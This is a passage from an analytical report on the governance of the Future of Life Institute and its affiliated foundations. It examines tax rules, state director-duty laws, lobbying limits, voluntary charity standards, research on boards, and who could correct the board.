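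Read literally, the rule could treat the $45.2 million that FLI received from the Lightcone Foundation in 2025 as an excess benefit. FLI is the foundation's largest known contributor, and the exception for public charities leaves out supporting organizations, which FLI now is. FLI probably doesn't owe the tax, because Congress was trying to stop donors from taking their money back and a Treasury regulation excludes tax-exempt charities from the insiders who owe it. The foundation answered no to a question about excess-benefit payments in its 2022 return on Civic Intelligence, but it had made no grants to FLI by then. Its answers for later years would show how its accountants read the rule.

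The rule on common control also limits how FLI can reform its board. A Type II organization normally satisfies the rule if a majority of its directors also make up a majority of the supported charity's board. In 2022, FLF's board consisted of four of FLI's five directors. If FLI added four outsiders and FLF's board stayed the same, only four of FLI's nine directors would sit on both boards, and FLI would have to show common control another way. The simplest solution would be to give some of the newcomers seats on FLF's board.

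### Directors' duties in three states

The three main organizations are subject to different states' laws. Pennsylvania, California and Nevada all impose some version of the duties of care and loyalty, but their rules differ in ways that matter for FLI.

Pennsylvania, where FLI is incorporated, does not let a charity divert property from its charitable purpose without a court order. FLI's known transfers to affiliates do not look like diversions, because the Lightcone Foundation and FLF have nearly the same mission as FLI.

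California limits the share of "interested persons" on a charity's board to 49 percent. The term covers anyone the charity has paid in the past year for work other than serving as a director, along with that person's close relatives. The limit does not bind FLI, which is a Pennsylvania corporation. If it had applied in 2025, whether FLI met it would have depended on which director received the consulting fee. The two paid directors made up 40 percent of the board, but if the consultant was Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark would also have counted as a close relative, raising the share to 60 percent.

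FLF may be closer to a real problem, because the Lightcone Foundation's return lists California as FLF's legal home. If that is right, and if FLF paid Tegmark in 2023 and 2024 while keeping its four directors from 2022, he and Chita-Tegmark made up half of the board, just over California's limit. Neither the payment nor the board's membership in those years is certain, but both could be checked against FLF's returns.

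Nevada protects directors the most of the three states. Its nonprofit law generally makes them personally liable for damages only if a breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A claim for damages against careless directors would therefore be hardest to win in Nevada, where the group has its largest known fund.

### Lobbying and the private foundation alternative

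A charity may lobby, but it may not support or oppose candidates for office. It can either accept a vague limit, under which lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its work, or choose a fixed one. The fixed limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its mission each year, plus a percentage of further spending that falls in steps to 5 percent, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity reaches the ceiling when it spends $17 million, roughly what FLI spent in 2024. No more than a quarter of the limit may go to "grassroots" lobbying, which urges the public to contact legislators about specific legislation.

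FLI's $277,827 in lobbying fees for 2024 would use up 28 percent of the $1 million ceiling. Staff time spent on lobbying also counts, and Schedule C of the return should show the full amount. The ceiling did not rise when FLI's spending reached $46.2 million in 2025. Most public campaigning about AI falls outside the definition of lobbying because it doesn't ask people to act on a bill, but a large advertising campaign for a specific bill could easily exceed the $250,000 grassroots limit. Founding more charities would not necessarily let FLI lobby more, because the rules can treat organizations with interlocking boards as a single group with one ceiling.

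Private foundations face much tighter limits on lobbying than public charities do, because a heavy tax makes almost all of it impractical. Greater freedom to lobby may be the most important thing FLI gains from being a public charity. The rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year would matter far less. Five percent of the Lightcone Foundation's assets at the end of 2022 is about $7.4 million, and the foundation gave away $10 million in 2022 and several times as much in 2024.

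The ban on insider dealings would not stop Tegmark and Aguirre from drawing salaries. It forbids a foundation from renting an office from a director, even at a bargain price, but it allows reasonable pay for professional work that the foundation needs.

The largest difference would have been in disclosure. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which requires them to name each grant recipient, including foreign ones. If FLI had been a private foundation in 2022, it would have had to name the recipients of the $180.9 million missing from its lists of American grants.

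### Two sets of voluntary standards

BBB Wise Giving Alliance and Independent Sector, an association of charities and foundations, both publish good-practice standards for charities that have no legal force. The Alliance evaluates charities against 20 standards and marks each as met, not met or unable to verify. Independent Sector's 33 principles began as self-regulation. According to its *Principles for Good Governance*, two US senators, Chuck Grassley and Max Baucus, encouraged it to convene an independent panel when some people called for more government oversight of charities.

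The numbered standards in the table come from BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *BBB Standards for Charity Accountability*, and the numbered principles come from Independent Sector's *Principles for Good Governance Overview* (2026). The findings are based only on public documents, so an evaluator able to question FLI might reach different conclusions on some of them.

| Test | Source | Record | Finding |
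|---|---|---|---|
| At least five voting directors | Standard 2, Principle 10 | FLI has five | Met |
| The same test for affiliates | Standard 2, Principle 10 | FLF and the Lightcone Foundation each had four in 2022 | Not met |
| No more than one paid director on a board of five, counting spouses | Standard 4 | FLI paid at least two in 2025 | Not met |
| At least two-thirds of directors independent | Principle 12 | FLI reported two of five in 2024 | Not met |
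| Separate chief executive, chair and treasurer | Principle 14 | Aguirre was executive director and treasurer in 2023; FLI lists no treasurer now | Not met in 2023, unable to verify now |
| A policy on the length and number of terms | Principle 17 | FLI has published none | Unable to verify |
| A conflict-of-interest policy that the board enforces | Standard 1, Principle 3 | FLI has a detailed policy but no public record of its use | Policy met, enforcement unable to verify |
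| At least three full board meetings a year | Standard 3 | FLI publishes no minutes | Unable to verify |
| At least 65 percent of spending on programs | Standard 8 | 96 percent in 2025 | Met |
| Unrestricted reserves no more than three times yearly expenses | Standard 10 | Less than a tenth of FLI's expenses in 2025 | Met |
| Independent audit | Standard 11, Principle 21 | FLI's 2025 accounts have one | Met |
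| Fundraising costs reported accurately | Standard 13 | FLI reported none for 2025 | Probably not met |
| Income, expenses and net assets on the website | Standard 17 | FLI's finances page gives only expenses but links to a tax return | Partly met |

FLI does well on the financial tests and badly on those about who sits on the board. It passes the size test with exactly five members, the fewest allowed. The Alliance explains that five is a minimum meant to stop one or two people from holding all the power, rather than an ideal number.

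The Alliance's rule on paid directors allows a board of five to have one, who may not be chair or treasurer. FLI did not meet the rule in 2022, when it paid three directors, including its board president and treasurer. Nor did it in 2023, when it paid Aguirre, who was treasurer, and Chita-Tegmark, whose pay also made Tegmark "indirectly compensated". It may have met the rule in 2024, when it paid only Aguirre directly. An affiliate paid Tegmark that year, and the Alliance counts pay from an affiliate only when accounting rules require the two organizations to publish combined accounts. The outcome therefore depended partly on which charity paid Tegmark. An evaluator could still count him as a paid director in 2024 if it found that FLI had repaid the affiliate for his work.

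According to the Future of Life Institute's audited accounts for 2025, two directors received money directly from the institute, so it exceeded the limit again. Adding directors to meet the limit would be impractical, because a board needs 20 members to have two paid ones.

Independent Sector's two-thirds rule is easier to satisfy. FLI could meet it by adding four independent directors, for a total of six out of nine. Adding only two would raise the share to just 57 percent. Alternatively, FLI and its affiliates could stop paying Tegmark. The rule disqualifies a director because of a spouse only if that spouse is paid or otherwise benefits financially, so he and Chita-Tegmark would both count as independent, as would four of the existing five directors in total.

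By this definition, every member of the unpaid board of 2014 to 2020 was independent, although all five were founders and two were married to each other. The standards mainly measure financial interest, so they are poor at detecting friendship, shared history or loyalty to a project, which are more likely to cause bad judgment on a board of founders.

The spending and reserve tests also miss a good deal, and a donor who relied on the reserve test would learn almost nothing about the group's wealth. Grants made up 98 percent of FLI's spending in 2022, so it would have easily passed the spending test that year, even though at least half of its grants went to affiliates. At the end of 2021 it held 33 times its expenses for that year, far above the reserve limit of three. The Alliance also allows a charity to use its current budget, however, and a budget that included the 2022 transfers would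 have cut the ratio to about 1.4. Most of the group's known money is now in the Lightcone Foundation, which at the end of 2022 held nearly 15 times what it had spent that year. But the foundation classed the money as restricted by the donor, and the reserve test counts only unrestricted funds.

FLI has a minor but easily checked problem with how it reports fundraising costs. Its 2025 accounts state that it "did not conduct any fundraising activities", while its finances page describes "limited fundraising" in the same year and invites donations. The amounts are probably trivial, but the Alliance expects a charity to report a fundraising category however small the cost, and says that a charity reporting zero will usually fail.

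Buterin's complaint has a basis in Principle 28 that it lacks in law. Under that principle, charities should use contributions in line with the donor's intent, including the intent described in fundraising materials. If FLI solicited the gift with the roadmap he remembers, the roadmap could count as fundraising material even though he set no legal conditions. Whether FLI departed from the roadmap would depend on its wording.

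The BBB Wise Giving Alliance may soon change its charity standards. Its *BBB Charity Standards Revision Project* describes plans for a shorter set. The project has advisers from large charities and the New York attorney general's office, and the Alliance had hoped to release a draft in the first quarter of 2026. The findings above are based on the existing standards.

### Research on boards

Francie Ostrower surveyed more than 5,100 American nonprofits for *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007), an Urban Institute study. She found that boards were less active in financial oversight when the chief executive had a vote. Boards were also less engaged in most of their work, except fundraising, when the organization valued friendship with existing directors in recruiting new ones. Both findings are relevant to FLI because its chief executive votes and its directors founded it together.

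The survey also found that insider transactions are fairly common, which is a reason not to treat every one as a scandal. About a fifth of the nonprofits had bought or rented something from a board member or an associated company in the previous two years, and the share was about twice as high among those spending more than $10 million.

Erica Harris, Christine Petrovits and Michelle Yetman studied misconduct more directly in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (2017), using reports of theft and misuse of assets on Form 990. Such losses were less likely at charities with audits, and at those that lenders or government funders monitored. FLI has an audit, but it has no bank loans on its balance sheet and refuses government money, so it lacks the other two kinds of monitoring. Its finances page does not mention this drawback of its independence from funders.

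This research applies only partly to FLI. The studies find associations, which may arise because well-run charities are more likely to adopt good governance practices. Their samples consist mostly of ordinary nonprofits, few of which depend on a sister charity for 99 percent of their revenue. Theft is also a poor proxy for the main worry about FLI, which is that its directors could honestly spend large sums on a mistaken strategy or on their own projects. The evidence is a reason to want more outsiders on the board, but it doesn't show how much they would improve FLI's decisions.

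### Other organizations in the field

Family control is common in philanthropy. Good Ventures, which supplies much of the money for Coefficient Giving's grants, is the private foundation of a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But they are giving away their own fortune, while Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark help control one that someone else donated. The public subsidizes both kinds of charity through tax exemption, but outsiders have a stronger claim to a say in the second kind, because a donor's family has at least borne most of the cost of its own mistakes.

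Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving disclose their grants better than FLI does. As a private foundation, Good Ventures must name its domestic and foreign recipients, and Coefficient Giving publishes a searchable database of grants with their amounts and purposes. FLI has web pages for some of its grants but has never published a full list for 2022.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, several people assess applications and advise wealthy donors, most prominently Tallinn, on which grants to make. The fund publishes the recommended recipients and amounts, so it is more open about its grants than FLI is, but the donors make the final decision and no independent board can overrule them. The EA Forum's entry on FLI lists $500,000 from the fund to FLI. Some or all of that may have been Tallinn's money, which would give a rough figure for gifts that FLI mentions without stating an amount.

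The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for AI safety, also publishes its grants, including many to individuals. A committee of fund managers chooses the grants, but the fund is part of a larger organization with its own trustees, so the managers do not make up the whole governing board.

Some organizations in the field have had weaker boards than FLI's. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and has no connection with the Lightcone Foundation. Oliver Habryka was its only voting director in 2024, according to its return on Civic Intelligence. In January 2025, he selected and approved a board of independent trustees. A founder who picks the trustees may choose friends, but FLI has not taken even this step in 12 years, though it has far more money at stake.

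### Who could correct the board

Regulators have the strongest powers over FLI but the least reason to use them. The attorney general of Pennsylvania could ask a court to remove FLI's directors, and California and Nevada have similar authority over charities in those states. But these offices usually act on theft, self-dealing or misuse of funds, and none would step in because FLI backed the wrong policy. The IRS examines well under 1 percent of charities' returns each year. Anyone may send it a complaint, but confidentiality rules prevent it from telling the complainant what it did.

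Outside donors gave FLI only $36,821 in 2025, so they have almost no power over it. Grantees could refuse FLI's money or criticize its strategy, but those hoping for another grant have a reason not to criticize it.

FLI's staff, who numbered 40 in September 2026, know more than either group. The board would find it hard to ignore if several senior people resigned publicly. But staff power is mostly informal, since the board can replace the chief executive, who can replace the staff. Independent Sector recommends a written policy that protects employees who report wrongdoing in good faith, and charities report on Form 990 whether they have one.

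Journalists and the public have no vote on the board, but they can embarrass it, and they have some little-used rights to information. California requires charities that operate there and have at least $2 million in revenue to make audited accounts available within nine months of the end of the year. Principle 20 goes further and asks charities that pay their directors to tell anyone who asks how much they pay and why. A reporter could ask FLI this about Tegmark's pay, and a refusal would fall short of that standard.

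FLI's own directors are best placed to correct its board. Any director can inspect the records, have an objection recorded in the minutes and resign publicly. Pennsylvania law also lets a single director ask a court to remove a colleague for fraud, dishonesty or gross abuse of authority, so Tallinn or Krakovna could seek a colleague's removal on those grounds without winning a board vote.

Tallinn may have more power at the Lightcone Foundation than at FLI. FLI's board has five members, but the foundation's had four in 2022, so a motion there needed three votes if all four took part. If the membership is unchanged, any two directors who vote together can block the foundation's grants, which provide nearly all of FLI's income. Tallinn and Aguirre could therefore stop FLI's funding over the objections of Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, who could do the same to them.
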